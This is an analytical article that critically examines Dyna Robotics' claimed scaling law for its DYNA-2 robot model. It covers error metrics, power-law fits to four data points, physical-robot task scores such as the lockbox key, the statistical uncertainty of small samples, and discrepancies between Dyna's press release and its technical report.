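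However, the labels describe a gripper's actions more fully than a dexterous hand's. A wrist position and a grasp signal specify nearly everything a two-finger gripper does, but the dexterous hands in Dyna's tests have 20 degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving. If Dyna's grasp signal is a single number, as in *Open-HumanWAM*, the model has to learn about individual fingers from the video or the robot data.

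That robot data is also harder to collect. Ma said in the same interview that steering a five-fingered hand remotely is much more difficult than steering a gripper, and that operators struggle to do it quickly, which is one reason demonstrations with such hands tend to look slow. A more human hand might therefore gain more from pre-training but make post-training data harder to collect. To find out which effect is larger, Dyna would have to test both kinds of hand on the same task at each amount of human video.

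## Read the error curves

Dyna's scaling laws describe how well DYNA-2 predicts movements in recordings, a test in which no robot moves. The company tested the model at each of the four amounts of pre-training video, on recordings of people and of robots, and then fitted power laws to the results.

### What the scores measure

The model receives the camera images, body position and written instruction from one moment in a recording, then predicts the next action chunk. A computer compares the prediction with what the person or robot did next, repeats this at many moments and averages the results.

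For predicted numbers p and recorded numbers r, the action error, or mean squared error (MSE), is

MSE = (1/n) · Σ (p_i − r_i)²

Dyna also reported the L1 error, which is the average size of the misses, unsquared. Suppose a movement consists of three numbers, and the model predicts 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 when the recording has 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5. The misses are 0.1, 0 and 0.4, so the L1 error is 0.17 and the MSE is 0.057. The largest miss accounts for 94% of the MSE, so the MSE depends mostly on how often a model is badly wrong.

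Accuracy at a tolerance is the share of predictions that come within a set distance of the recording. Dyna used tolerances of 0.1 and 0.5, which don't translate into centimetres because a movement combines positions, angles and grip.

The tolerance probably applies to several numbers at once. After training on a million hours, DYNA-2 came within 0.5 on 47% of its predictions for human video and missed by more on the other 53%. If each prediction were a single number, the L1 error would be at least 0.53 × 0.5 = 0.265, but it was 0.127. Unless Dyna used different units for the two scores, a prediction must count as accurate only if a whole movement, or a whole chunk of movements, is close to the recording.

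Strict scoring of this kind magnifies small improvements. Suppose each movement has 16 numbers, as in *Open-HumanWAM*'s labels, and each number independently has a 77.5% chance of being close enough. All 16 will be close enough 1.7% of the time. Raising each number's chance by about two percentage points, to 79.6%, increases that accuracy by about half, to 2.6%.

### Why a lower error may not mean a better robot

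A model's mistakes don't build up when it is tested on a recording. If the model predicts a reach that is two centimetres too short, the next image still shows the hand where the operator put it. On a real robot, the camera would show the hand two centimetres short, and the model would have to make its next prediction from there.

Action error can also favour bad movements over good ones. In the earlier example, people pass a cup on the left (−1) as often as on the right (+1). A model that always predicts 0 hits the cup and has a squared error of 1 every time. A model that picks a side at random avoids the cup, but it matches the recording only half the time, for an error of 0. Otherwise it misses by 2, for a squared error of 4, so its average squared error is 2, twice that of the model that hits the cup.

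*Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (Allshire, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that using fewer steps to turn noise into a movement lowered the models' action error but didn't make the robot any better. Dyna's comparison is therefore fair only if all four models used the same number of steps.

The same researchers checked whether scores on recordings correlate with success on a physical robot. They trained many versions of their models on robot data and had each version throw bottles into a bin, load a dish rack and turn mugs upright, with 50 attempts at each task. Versions with lower action error on held-out recordings generally did better, and of the three measures the researchers tried, action error correlated most strongly with success. Training loss also correlated significantly with success, but loss on held-out recordings did not. In one model,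 the held-out loss got worse late in training while the robot kept improving.

Dyna's choice of action error was therefore sensible. But Allshire and colleagues, whose models had already trained on the robot in question, warn that such measures "cannot reliably predict task success rates". Dyna measured errors on robot recordings before its models had trained on any robot data, so those errors are a less direct guide to how a robot will perform after post-training.

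### Predicting people

On the 100 hours of held-out human video, the four models scored as follows:

| Hours of pre-training video | MSE | L1 error | Accuracy at 0.1 | Accuracy at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 0.140 | 0.017 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 | 0.057 | 0.131 | 0.021 | 0.44 |
| 100,000 | 0.056 | 0.129 | 0.024 | 0.45 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.054 | 0.127 | 0.026 | 0.47 |

Every score improved at every step, but most of them only slightly. Dyna's formula for the MSE is

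MSE = 0.0691·D^(−0.0184)

where D is the number of hours. Ten times as much video multiplies the error by 10^(−0.0184), or 0.96, which is a reduction of about 4%. A thousand times as much reduces it by about 12%. Because the MSE is a squared quantity, the typical miss, which is its square root, shrank by only about 7%, from 0.249 to 0.232.

To halve the MSE at this rate, Dyna would need about 2×10^16 times as much video (2^(1/0.0184)). If it started with a million hours, everyone on Earth would have to film whenever they were awake for nearly 500 million years to produce that much.

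Accuracy at 0.1 increased much more, by about half. Dyna's team treats it as a sign of precise movement, which matters for jobs such as putting a key in a lock. But because the measure probably requires many numbers to be right at once, each number may have improved only slightly. Even with a million hours, the model met the stricter tolerance on fewer than 3 predictions in 100.

### Predicting robots

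The test on robot recordings matters more to Dyna's claim. The company used recordings of 39 tasks, 12 of its own and 27 from ABC, a public dataset that Allshire and colleagues released in June 2026. All the recordings show pairs of stationary YAM arms with six joints each. ABC contains about 3,500 hours of teleoperation across 195 tasks, including folding boxes, making paper planes and taking credit cards out of wallets. A station with two arms costs about $8,000.

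ABC's files include the position and angle of each gripper, and how far it is open on a scale from 0 to 1. These correspond roughly to the wrist poses and grasp signals in Dyna's labels for human video.

| Hours of pre-training video | Measured MSE | Change from the row above | MSE on Dyna's fitted line | Accuracy at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.180 | – | 0.187 | 0.067 |
| 10,000 | 0.174 | −3% | 0.159 | 0.074 |
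| 100,000 | 0.124 | −29% | 0.135 | 0.136 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.117 | −6% | 0.114 | 0.159 |

The fitted line is

MSE = 0.306·D^(−0.0713)

so each tenfold increase in video should lower the error by about 15%. None of the three increases did. Two lowered it by much less and one by nearly twice as much. About four-fifths of the whole improvement came between 10,000 and 100,000 hours.

The error fell 35% overall, about three times as much as on human video, and accuracy at 0.5 more than doubled. By the fitted formula, halving the error would take about 17,000 times as much video. Starting from a million hours, that is 17 billion hours, or about two hours of footage from everyone alive. Planning to collect that much would be absurd, though the figure for human video is far larger.

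The human and robot results follow different patterns, although Dyna Robotics' description of "the first human-to-robot scaling law for robotics" could suggest that one law covers both. The exponent for robots is almost four times the one for people. On human video, error fell most between 1,000 and 10,000 hours and least between 10,000 and 100,000. On robot recordings it was the other way round. The robot results could not have been predicted from the human results alone.

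TMTPost described the finding more carefully in the introduction to its interview with Jason Ma. It wrote that, as the amount of human video grew, the model got better at predicting robot actions it had not seen in pre-training. The results support that statement.

### The case for a real trend

Dyna reported six sets of scores, four on human video and two on robot recordings. Each set compares the same four models, trained on increasing amounts of video. Scores improved with every increase, 18 times in all. If more video made no difference, the four scores in a set would fall in this order only once in 24 times. The odds for the six sets can't be multiplied together, because sets that share the same models aren't independent. Still, chance is an unlikely explanation for such a consistent pattern.

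Repeated people and rooms can't explain the gains on robot recordings. Dyna's models improved more on robot recordings than on recordings of people, so they must have learned something about handling objects that doesn't depend on whether a person or a robot is doing it.

The range of dataset sizes is also impressive. Dyna increased the amount of video a thousandfold, and even the last step, which added 900,000 hours, improved every measure somewhat. The results give a company with 100,000 hours no reason to expect that more video would make its model worse.

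### Testing the word "law"

Each of Dyna's straight lines has two adjustable numbers and is fitted to four points, which leaves very little information for checking whether a straight line is the right shape. The trend could be real even if it doesn't follow a straight line.

Dyna gives an R² for each fit, which is the share of the variation between the points that the line accounts for. An R² of 1 means that every point lies exactly on the line. The values are 0.919 for the MSE on human video and 0.884 for the MSE on robot recordings. With only four points, though, almost any steady decline gets a high R². Even two equal values followed by two equal lower ones, which fall in a single step rather than gradually, give an R² of 0.80.

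The robot results look rather like a step. An error of 0.177 below some amount of video between 10,000 and 100,000 hours, and 0.1205 above it, comes within 3% of all four measurements. Dyna's power law is off by 10% at 10,000 hours and 8% at 100,000. The comparison is biased toward the step, because the step has three adjustable numbers (two levels and a position) and its position can be chosen after seeing the data. But the four points give no reason to prefer a smooth line.

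The slope is uncertain too. If the points scatter randomly around a true straight line, the usual 95% confidence interval for the exponent runs from about −0.15 to slightly above zero. With an exponent of −0.15, halving the error would take about 100 times as much video, and at the upper end of the interval more video would not reduce the error at all.

A curve that levels off also fits. For human video, one such formula is

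MSE = 0.053 + 0.07·D^(−0.3)

which gives 0.062, 0.057, 0.055 and 0.054 for the four amounts. Dyna measured 0.062, 0.057, 0.056 and 0.054. Dyna's own formula gives 0.061, 0.058, 0.056 and 0.054. The new formula has an extra adjustable number and comes slightly closer, so the data can't separate the two. In the new formula, however, the error can never go below 0.053, and at a million hours it is almost there already.

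The error must have some floor, because no model can always predict which side of a cup a particular person will choose, but Dyna's power law would eventually bring the error toward zero.

Other researchers have used formulas that allow for this. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, studied models that predict how a scene will change when a robot acts. The models predict a compressed description of the next image and not the image itself. The team, led from Meta, related prediction error L to the amount of computation C used in training:

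L = A·C^(α − γ·ln C) + E

E is the floor. The γ term lets the slope change as C grows, so the error above the floor can follow a curve on logarithmic axes as well as a straight line. The formula has four adjustable numbers, so it could fit Dyna's four points closely, but that would prove nothing. Zholus and colleagues used models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters and found that the formula also predicted the error of models well beyond the range they had fitted.

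### Predicting the largest model from the smaller ones

The stricter check is to leave out the largest model, fit the line to the rest, and see how well it predicts the missing result. Hoffmann's team did something similar with Chinchilla. *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* (2024) reports a similar test on a model that learns to predict how its surroundings will change. The test model had 894 million parameters and was trained with ten times as much computation as any of the runs used to fit the formula. The best model size and amount of data agreed well with the forecast, but the training run did not quite reach the predicted loss.

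Dyna's published figures allow a rough version of this check. The table below uses straight lines on logarithmic axes, fitted only to the results at 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 hours. It also shows the prediction based on assuming that the last 900,000 hours would make no difference.

| Measure | Forecast from the line | Forecast of no change | Measured at 1,000,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human MSE | 0.053 | 0.056 | 0.054 |
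| Human L1 error | 0.123 | 0.129 | 0.127 |
| Human accuracy at 0.1 | 0.029 | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| Human accuracy at 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Robot MSE | 0.108 | 0.124 | 0.117 |
| Robot accuracy at 0.5 | 0.178 | 0.136 | 0.159 |

The line was too optimistic on all six measures, as the gains at a million hours were smaller than the earlier gains implied. Some of these shortfalls are small enough for rounding to matter. On three measures, including the MSE on robot recordings, the forecast of no change was more accurate than the line.

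The curves may be starting to level off, or the largest model may simply have trained too briefly to make full use of its video.

A forecast made even earlier would have missed in the opposite direction. A straight line through the results at 1,000 and 10,000 hours gives a robot error of 0.163 at a million hours, but the measured error was much lower, at 0.117. So "predictably" is the least supported part of Dyna's claim. The model improved with each increase in video, but nobody could have forecast by how much very well from the smaller runs.

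### The bend and the plateau

Dyna's team reported an inflection in the robot results between 10,000 and 100,000 hours. That is hard to reconcile with the company's claim that performance improves "smoothly and predictably".

The bend may be due to bad luck with the 10,000-hour model. If its error had been 0.150 instead of 0.174, the three reductions would have been 17%, 17% and 6%, and the curve would have had no notable bend. Accuracy at 0.5 and the physical robots' average score show the same jump, but they depend on the same pre-trained models and would reflect the same luck. The 10,000-hour model did rather well on human video, though, so anything that went wrong with it must have affected robots in particular.

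Alternatively, something about transfer from people to robots may need tens of thousands of hours of human video. Task success can jump while prediction error declines smoothly, as Zholus and colleagues saw in simulation, where only models trained with more than 10^22 arithmetic operations could solve tasks that involved pushing or moving objects. But Dyna's jump is in the prediction error itself, so a threshold for success can't explain it.

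More training runs would help settle the question. At 30,000 hours, Dyna's power law predicts a robot error of 0.147, while a sharp step would give roughly 0.18 or 0.12, depending on where the step falls. Repeating the 10,000-hour run with a different sample of video would show how much the error depends on the sample. Both experiments need only a small fraction of the footage Dyna already has.

The bend also affects the claim that performance improves "without hitting plateaus", because the robot curve has a nearly flat stretch. Increasing the amount of video tenfold, to 10,000 hours, reduced the robot error by 3%, while the next 90,000 hours reduced it by 29%. The later drop supports Dyna's optimism, since a researcher who stopped at 10,000 hours might reasonably have concluded that more video wasn't worth buying, and would have been wrong.

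The robot error may now be in another slow stretch. It fell by 0.050 between 10,000 and 100,000 hours of video, but by only 0.007 over the next 900,000 hours. Each extra hour therefore reduced the error about one-seventieth as much as in the previous stretch. Diminishing returns are normal for a power law, but on Dyna's fitted line each extra hour would still have reduced the error about one-twelfth as much. Four points are too few to tell whether the slowdown is temporary.

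### Ten million hours

Dyna's next goal is ten million hours. How much that would help depends on which curve is right, and the curves' predictions differ enough that the result would help show which one is.

| Assumption | Robot MSE at 10,000,000 hours |
|---|---|
| Dyna's power law continues | 0.097 |
| The last 6% reduction repeats | 0.110 |
| The error has levelled off | 0.116 |

The bottom row comes from an S-shaped curve:

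MSE = 0.116 + 0.065 / (1 + (D/33,000)^1.77)

The curve starts at about 0.181, falls fastest around 33,000 hours and then flattens. It matches all four of Dyna's measurements to within 0.001, but a curve with four adjustable numbers should fit four points that closely, so the match isn't evidence that the curve is right. It still shows that Dyna's results are compatible with almost no improvement from the next nine million hours.

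The power law forecasts an error of 0.097, but the usual 95% prediction interval runs from about 0.05 to about 0.18. The top of that interval is as bad as Dyna's result at 1,000 hours. Nobody seriously expects the error to rise that far, and the interval is calculated by assuming random scatter around a straight line. It is wide because there are only two data points beyond the two needed to define a line, too few to estimate the scatter well.

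If Dyna trains on ten million hours and measures an error near 0.097 on the same recordings, the power law will have passed a meaningful test. An error between 0.11 and 0.12 would suggest that the curve is flattening, at least for a model of this size and training length. The human test would be much less useful because Dyna's formula predicts an MSE of 0.051 there and the formula with a floor predicts 0.054, and differences between training runs could easily hide that gap.

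### What outsiders can check

Dyna kept the model, code and training data private at launch. It also ran and scored the tests itself, as *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* noted. The newsletter added that the 27 tasks from ABC make a partial replication possible.

Anyone can download those recordings. XDOF, one of the organisations behind the dataset, asks users to share their contact details and offers *ABC-130k* under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. Its download page lists 3,590.7 hours and 130,703 recordings, while Allshire and colleagues give 3,553 hours and 134,806 recordings, so a careful replication would need to use the same version of the files as Dyna, as well as the same 27 tasks.

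Without DYNA-2's weights, an outside group would have to train its own model on its own human video and test it on ABC. The results could show whether a similar model's error also falls as the amount of video grows, though they couldn't confirm Dyna's exact figures. The 50,000 hours that Juncheng Ma's team collected for *Open-HumanWAM* would cover much of the range in which Dyna found the bend, so the group wouldn't need a million hours.

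The details of the test matter as much as the recordings. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* describes an independent developer's rebuild of LeWorldModel, a small planning model from a team that includes the AI researcher Yann LeCun. The LeWorldModel paper's appendix and published code specified different goals and time limits. The original team's trained model succeeded 14% of the time under one set of instructions and 84% under the other. Dyna's action errors could likewise depend on how it scaled the movements, how far ahead the model had to predict and how many steps it used to remove the noise.

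Dyna could make its results much easier to check without releasing the model. If it published the movements that each of the four models predicted for the ABC recordings, along with the scoring code, anyone could calculate the errors and see whether the bend appears in most of the 27 tasks or only a few. If Dyna also released the weights, outsiders could test the model in ABC's free simulator. Allshire and colleagues tested 12 versions of their models there and on physical robots, and found a correlation of 0.91 between the average progress each version made in the two settings.

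## Check the results on real robots

A model can get better at predicting recorded movements without getting better at the job, so Dyna also tested its four models on physical robots. Their average score rose with each increase in pre-training video, from 20% with 1,000 hours to 53% with a million. But most of the last increase came from one task, turning the key of a lockbox.

### The test

Dyna post-trained the model from each rung on 14 tasks. These included turning the key, tying a rope, scooping food, packing a first-aid kit, preparing clothes hangers and fetching a particular drink from a fridge. For each task, all four models learned from the same robot data, which totaled at most ten hours.

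The robots had three kinds of body: a pair of YAM arms with two-finger grippers, the same arms with five-fingered hands (the WUJI-2, with 20 degrees of freedom), and a prototype of Dyna's half-humanoid. The average combines all three, so it could rise even if results on one did not improve. A separate average for each would show whether the benefit of human video depends on the robot's shape, as Jason Ma expects.

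In the Silicon Valley 101 interview that TMTPost published, Ma described Dyna's work on the five-fingered hands as purely basic research and said the company has no plans yet to deploy them. Results with these hands are evidence about what pre-training can carry over to a new body, but they don't mean a product is close.

An average of 53% would be a poor result for a robot at work, but Dyna was comparing four models and needed tasks that some of them would fail. If all four had scored 100%, the test couldn't have shown which was better.

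### How Dyna scored the attempts

Researchers usually score a robot's attempts by success rate, which counts only finished tasks, or by progress, which also gives credit for completed stages. For example, the Chinese portal 网易's *机器人看人类视频，究竟能学到哪一步？* (2026) describes an attempt by DreamZero, NVIDIA's world-action model, to put bread in an oven. The robot picked up the bread and carried it to the oven, but got stuck because its plan had left out opening the door. That attempt counts as a failure in a success rate, but might earn half marks for progress.

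Dyna's normalised scores run from 0 to 100%, and the score for the key task is a success rate. According to 网易, the million-hour model turned the key in 9 of 10 attempts, and the other three models failed. Neither Dyna's press release nor *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* gives the number of attempts or the scoring rules for the other tasks.

The scores for twisting off a bottle cap are 10%, 10%, 40% and 50%, which would fit ten pass-or-fail attempts. The scores for fetching a drink are 58%, 75%, 83% and 83%, which match 7, 9, 10 and 10 out of 12, so Dyna may have made 12 attempts, or six worth two points each. Either way, a single attempt could move a score by 8 to 10 points.

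Dyna scored its own tests, and neither source mentions blind scoring, in which the scorer doesn't know which model is controlling the robot. Blind scoring matters little for the key, which either turns or doesn't, but it matters more for a task such as packing a first-aid kit if the marks depend on how well the robot did it. The person who sets up each attempt can also affect the result unintentionally, for instance by placing the lockbox at a slightly easier angle when testing the model they expect to win.

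The order of the tests is another possible problem. If Dyna tested the smaller models first and the largest a week later, a change in the lighting or a new set of gripper pads could have improved the largest model's results. Shuffling the order of the models and hiding their names from the testers would prevent both problems with almost no extra work.

### How much the key contributes

The table shows the average for all 14 tasks and the scores for three of them. The last column shows the estimated average for the 13 tasks other than the key.

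| Hours of pre-training video | All 14 tasks | Lockbox key | Bottle cap | Drink retrieval | 13 tasks without the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 0% | 10% | 58% | 21.5% |
| 10,000 | 28% | 0% | 10% | 75% | 30.2% |
| 100,000 | 45% | 0% | 40% | 83% | 48.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 53% | 90% | 50% | 83% | 50.2% |

The estimate assumes that Dyna gave every task equal weight and entered the key task at its success rate. Each task then supplies a fourteenth of the average. Going from 0 to 90% on the key adds 90/14 = 6.4 points, out of a total gain of 8 between 100,000 and 1,000,000 hours. For the other 13 tasks, the averages are

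(14 × 45 − 0) / 13 = 48.5%

(14 × 53 − 90) / 13 = 50.2%

so they gained only 1.7 points from the last 900,000 hours. They had gained 18 points from the 90,000 hours before that.

If Dyna rounded its averages to whole percentages, the true average gain was between 7 and 9 points across all 14 tasks, and between 0.6 and 2.8 points across the 13 tasks other than the key. Even allowing for rounding, the key accounted for at least 70% of the total gain.

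Partial credit would change the estimate more, but Dyna reports zero on the key task for all three smaller models. Partial credit is therefore unlikely unless those robots never completed even a first stage. If the 100,000-hour model had instead earned 40% for getting the key into the lock, and the million-hour model 95%, the key task would account for 3.9 of the 8 points, and the other tasks would have gained an average of 4.4 points each.

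The slowdown is slightly sharper if the bottle cap and drink tasks are also left out. The remaining 11 tasks averaged about 46% with 100,000 hours and 47% with a million, so allowing for rounding, they may not have improved at all.

The action error on robot recordings began to fall more slowly at the same point. So apart from the result with the key, the results on physical robots are no reason to think there was a large improvement that the error curve doesn't show.

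### Was the average predictable?

The average score does better than the action errors in a forecasting test. Because a score can't exceed 100%, it makes more sense to fit a straight line to the scores than to their logarithms, while keeping the hours on a logarithmic axis. A line fitted to the first three averages (20%, 28% and 45%) predicts 56% at a million hours, and Dyna measured 53%. This was clearly better than a forecast of no change, which would have been 45%.

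This is the best evidence in Dyna's results for the word "predictably", but it depends on the key task. For the other 13 tasks, the same method predicts 60%. The estimated result was 50%, so the forecast of no change (48.5%) was much closer. The forecast for all 14 tasks came out well because progress on the other tasks slowed just as the key task jumped from 0 to 90%, which nobody could have predicted from its three earlier scores of zero.

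The average over many tasks will rise fairly steadily if each task improves suddenly but at a different point. The drink task improved most between 1,000 and 10,000 hours of video, the bottle cap between 10,000 and 100,000, and the key beyond 100,000. If tasks generally improve this way, a company could forecast roughly how many of its tasks would improve with more video, but not which ones. With only 14 tasks, though, one jump still has a large effect on the average.

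### Best on nine tasks of fourteen

The million-hour model scored best on 9 of the 14 tasks. If all four models had been equally good, each would have come first on three or four tasks on average, and the chance of a particular model coming first on nine or more would have been about 1 in 460. So the million-hour model was better than the average of the four.

Coming first on nine of 14 tasks doesn't establish that the million-hour model was better than the 100,000-hour model, which is the comparison that matters to someone deciding whether to buy 900,000 more hours. If the two were equally good and one or the other came first on every task, the million-hour model would still win nine or more about one time in five by chance. The count also depends on how Dyna treated ties, such as the two scores of 83% for the drink.

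On the remaining five tasks, a smaller model did at least as well as the largest. With about ten attempts per task, a slightly better model will often score slightly lower by chance, so these results needn't mean that the extra video did any harm.

### What ten attempts can show

The robot turned the key in nine of ten attempts, which is too small a sample to estimate its true success rate precisely. A standard 95% interval for that rate (the Wilson interval, which suits small samples) runs from about 60% to 98%. The robot could therefore fail anywhere from once in 50 attempts to two times in five, and the higher failure rate would make it useless for most jobs.

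The zeros are uncertain too. A robot that turns the key 10% of the time would fail ten times in a row about a third of the time. If each of the smaller models had ten attempts and they were all about equally good, thirty failures would put their success rate below about 10%. If only one of them had some ability, its success rate could be as high as 25%, and ten failures in a row still wouldn't be very surprising.

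Even so, chance can't explain the gap between the million-hour model and the one below it. If the two were equally good and succeeded nine times in their twenty combined attempts, all nine successes would belong to the million-hour model only about once in 17,000 times. Picking the most striking result from 14 tasks makes such a gap somewhat more likely to appear by chance, but not enough to matter.

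The other two tasks provide weaker evidence. If Dyna made ten attempts with the bottle cap, the difference between 40% and 50% is one attempt, and the rise from 10% to 50% over the whole range would happen by luck about 7% of the time. For the drink, a rise from 7 to 10 successes in 12 attempts would happen by luck nearly 20% of the time. Both success rates rose, as the average did, but neither result would be convincing alone.

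The same uncertainty applies to the 13 tasks without the key. With ten pass-or-fail attempts at each, luck alone would typically shift the difference between two models by up to 6 points. The estimated gain of 1.7 points is therefore compatible with no real gain or with one of 8 points, so progress on these tasks may have slowed less than it appears. The gain of 27 points between 1,000 and 100,000 hours is more certain because it is much too large to be explained by luck.

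These calculations don't account for luck in training. If Dyna pre-trained one model at each rung and post-trained it once per task, the 90% applies to one trained model, and another trained the same way could do better or worse. Post-training the 100,000-hour model on the key task several more times would be an easy check. If one of those versions turned the key, the gap between the two rungs would look much less dramatic.

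More attempts would also narrow the interval. Allshire and colleagues used 50, and 45 successes in 50 attempts would give an interval of 79% to 96%. Giving all four of Dyna's models 50 attempts at all 14 tasks would take 2,800 attempts, or about 93 hours at two minutes each. Resetting the lockboxes would be tedious, but the testing would be far less work than filming a million hours of video.

### A threshold, or progress that the scoring hid?

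The jump on the key task may have happened because the ability to turn a key appears only after a very large amount of video. The robots may also have been getting steadily closer, but pass-or-fail scoring didn't show their progress until they succeeded.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) made the second argument about language models in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* OpenAI's GPT-3 models seemed to acquire arithmetic abruptly as they got larger when only fully correct answers counted. When the researchers instead measured how far each answer was from the correct one, the improvement with size was gradual. By using more test problems, they also found that smaller models were sometimes right, but too rarely for a short test to detect.

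Both points apply to a test with ten attempts, each of which succeeds only if the key turns. Suppose opening the lockbox takes five steps, and a robot has the same chance q of completing each one. Its success rate is then q⁵. If q rises from 40% to 50% to 60% over the three smaller models, the success rate rises from 1% to 3% to 8%, and ten attempts with each model would probably show little or no improvement.

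But if q kept rising only to 70%, the largest model would succeed just 17% of the time. For it to succeed 90% of the time, q has to be about 98%. The chance of failing at each step would have to drop from 40% to 2% with the last tenfold increase in video, after dropping by only a third over the previous two. In this example, most of the improvement came with that last increase, even after allowing for the way pass-or-fail scoring can make an improvement look more sudden than it was.

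The argument works better if the error is consistent. Suppose the key fits only if the robot places it within 1 millimetre of the right spot. A model that is typically 1.3 millimetres off, always in the same direction, and varies by about 0.15 millimetres between attempts would succeed about 2% of the time. A model that is typically 0.8 millimetres off in that direction, with the same variation, would succeed about 91% of the time. This would explain how success on the key task could rise from 0 to 90% while the error on robot recordings fell by only 6%.

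Later work on language models has found that some jumps in performance don't disappear with finer scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models of different sizes at the same pre-training loss. On some tasks, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell below a certain value, even when scored on a continuous scale. So a threshold can be real. For a robot, it also matters in practice even if the underlying progress is smooth, because turning a key halfway doesn't open the box.

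The threshold may depend on post-training. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found that training a language model further on a task made the jump appear in weaker models, and that with more of this data it appeared in still weaker ones. If the same is true of robots, the 100,000-hour model might turn the key if it were given 20 or 50 hours of robot data instead of at most ten. A company could then either buy 900,000 more hours of human video or record a few dozen more hours on the robot. For one task, recording on the robot would be far cheaper, but the video becomes worthwhile if it has the same effect on many tasks at once.

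A third possible explanation is that the smaller sets contained too little footage of people turning keys, which people rarely do. If such footage made up one part in 100,000 of Dyna's video, the smallest set would contain 36 seconds of it, the 100,000-hour set one hour and the largest set ten hours. The model might then have needed several hours of key footage rather than a million hours of general video. Dyna could check by searching its footage for locks and keys, adding the extra key footage to the 100,000-hour set and training a model on the result. If that model succeeded, filming the right actions would cost less than filming everything.

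To help separate these explanations, testers could record the furthest stage each robot reached: touching the key, gripping it, lining it up, or turning it partway. If the 100,000-hour model often turned the key partway, it made substantial progress despite scoring zero. If it never gripped the key properly, something more basic changed between 100,000 hours and a million. Testing a model trained on 300,000 hours would also show whether success rises gradually between those amounts.

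网易 sensibly concludes that the key task confirms that more pre-training can change what a robot does after identical post-training, but doesn't set a million-hour threshold for tasks in general. The bottle cap and drink tasks support this, since both improved with far less video.

### Where the press release differs

Dyna Robotics' press release refers to 15 benchmark tasks, but its technical report gives results for 14. The missing task couldn't change the million-hour model's average much. Whatever the model scored on that task, its average would be between 49% and 56%.

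The release also says that models with more human data "consistently performed better". The sentence begins with "aggregated", and the claim is true of the average across tasks. It does not hold for every task, since the largest model was best on only nine.

For the bottle cap task, the release gives 13 minutes of robot data and the report gives about 10. The difference may come from rounding or from trimming the recordings, and it hardly matters, since at 20 seconds per demonstration it means 39 examples instead of 30. The release is correct that DYNA-2 "could command" two robot hands to open a bottle, but it leaves out the success rate, which matters more and was 50%. The model pre-trained on 1,000 hours of human video scored only 10% after about the same amount of robot data, which is better evidence for pre-training.

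The best-known and most misleading number is the rise in success rates in "high-precision manufacturing tasks" from 20% to 80–90%, which Dyna attributes in the release to more pre-training alone. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* attributes the figure to one manufacturing task and notes that most coverage made it the headline result for scaling. It is easy to confuse with the average for all 14 tasks, which also starts at 20% but ends at 53%.

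The headline of *机器人 AI 模型 DYNA-2 登场* (2026), on the Chinese technology site IT之家, went further and gave the model's task success rate as 90%, without limiting it to any kind of task. The article itself connects the rise, from about 20%, with manufacturing.

None of the three tasks in the table follows that path. The key started at 0, the bottle cap ended at 50%, and the drink started at 58%. The range "80–90%" is also odd, because a single task would normally have one score at a million hours. Dyna may have combined several tasks or tested one more than once. Until the company names the task and gives the number of attempts, the figure is best treated as a favourable example. A buyer with a new task and ten hours of robot data has more reason to expect a result near the average, though it could be well above or below.

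## Separate the causes of the gains

Each time Dyna added human video, the model had more footage to predict and, for at least part of that footage, more labelled hand movements to learn from. Either could have improved the results. DYNA-2's lead over DYNA-1 could also come from differences in the two models' design. Dyna tested video prediction, unlabelled video and model design in separate experiments.

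### With and without video prediction

Dyna trained some models to predict both video and movements and others to predict movements only, then compared them on robot recordings of all 39 tasks. According to gmagazine, joint training gave better results on every task, whatever the amount of labelled video. As the data grew, the movement-only models overfitted badly while the jointly trained ones kept improving.

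If the two methods were equally good, joint training would have about a 1 in 550 billion chance of doing better on all 39 tasks. The true odds are less extreme, because one unlucky training run could lower all 39 results at once. But this would have to happen at every amount of data, so video prediction almost certainly helped.

Overfitting usually means that a model has memorised its training examples, and more data normally reduces it. Dyna's action-only models overfit more as the data grew, probably because all the extra data showed people. A model that only has to predict human movements can rely on cues such as the angle of the knuckles, which a gripper doesn't have. A model that also predicts video has to represent the towel and the table, which look much the same whether a person or a robot is folding. Dyna could test this explanation by hiding the hands in its human test video and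 seeing which model's predictions worsened more.

An overfitting model gets worse late in training, so the action-only models might have scored better if Dyna had stopped training them earlier. Unless Dyna compared each model at its best point, the test may exaggerate the benefit of video prediction.

Even so, the result means that a scaling law stated in hours alone is incomplete. A company that bought the same million hours and trained only on the movements shouldn't expect Dyna's curve. A fuller law would count labelled hours, A, separately from hours used for video prediction, V. In its simplest form, it might be

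error = k·A^(−α)·V^(−β)

where k sets the height of the curve. If Dyna labelled the same share of the footage on every rung, each rung had ten times as much of both as the one before, which multiplies the error by 10^(−(α+β)). The main experiment can therefore measure only the sum of the two exponents, which was 0.0713 on robot recordings. The curve would look the same if the labels did all the work (α = 0.0713, β = 0) or none of it (α = 0, β = 0.0713).

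### Adding video without labels

To separate the two, Dyna kept the labelled video at 50,000 hours and added footage that the model used only for video prediction.

| Unlabelled hours added | MSE on robot recordings | Error on human video, relative to no added hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.340 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.245 | 101% |
| 10,000 | 0.170 | 103% |
| 50,000 | 0.120 | 104% |

The error on robots fell by about 65%, while the error on people rose slightly. The extra video evidently helped the model apply to robots what it had learned from hands, rather than making it better at predicting hand movements in general.

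This may explain why, in the main results, more hours reduced the error on robots about three times as much as the error on people. If unlabelled video doesn't improve predictions about people, the improvement on people must have come from the labelled hours, while the improvement on robots could have come from both kinds.

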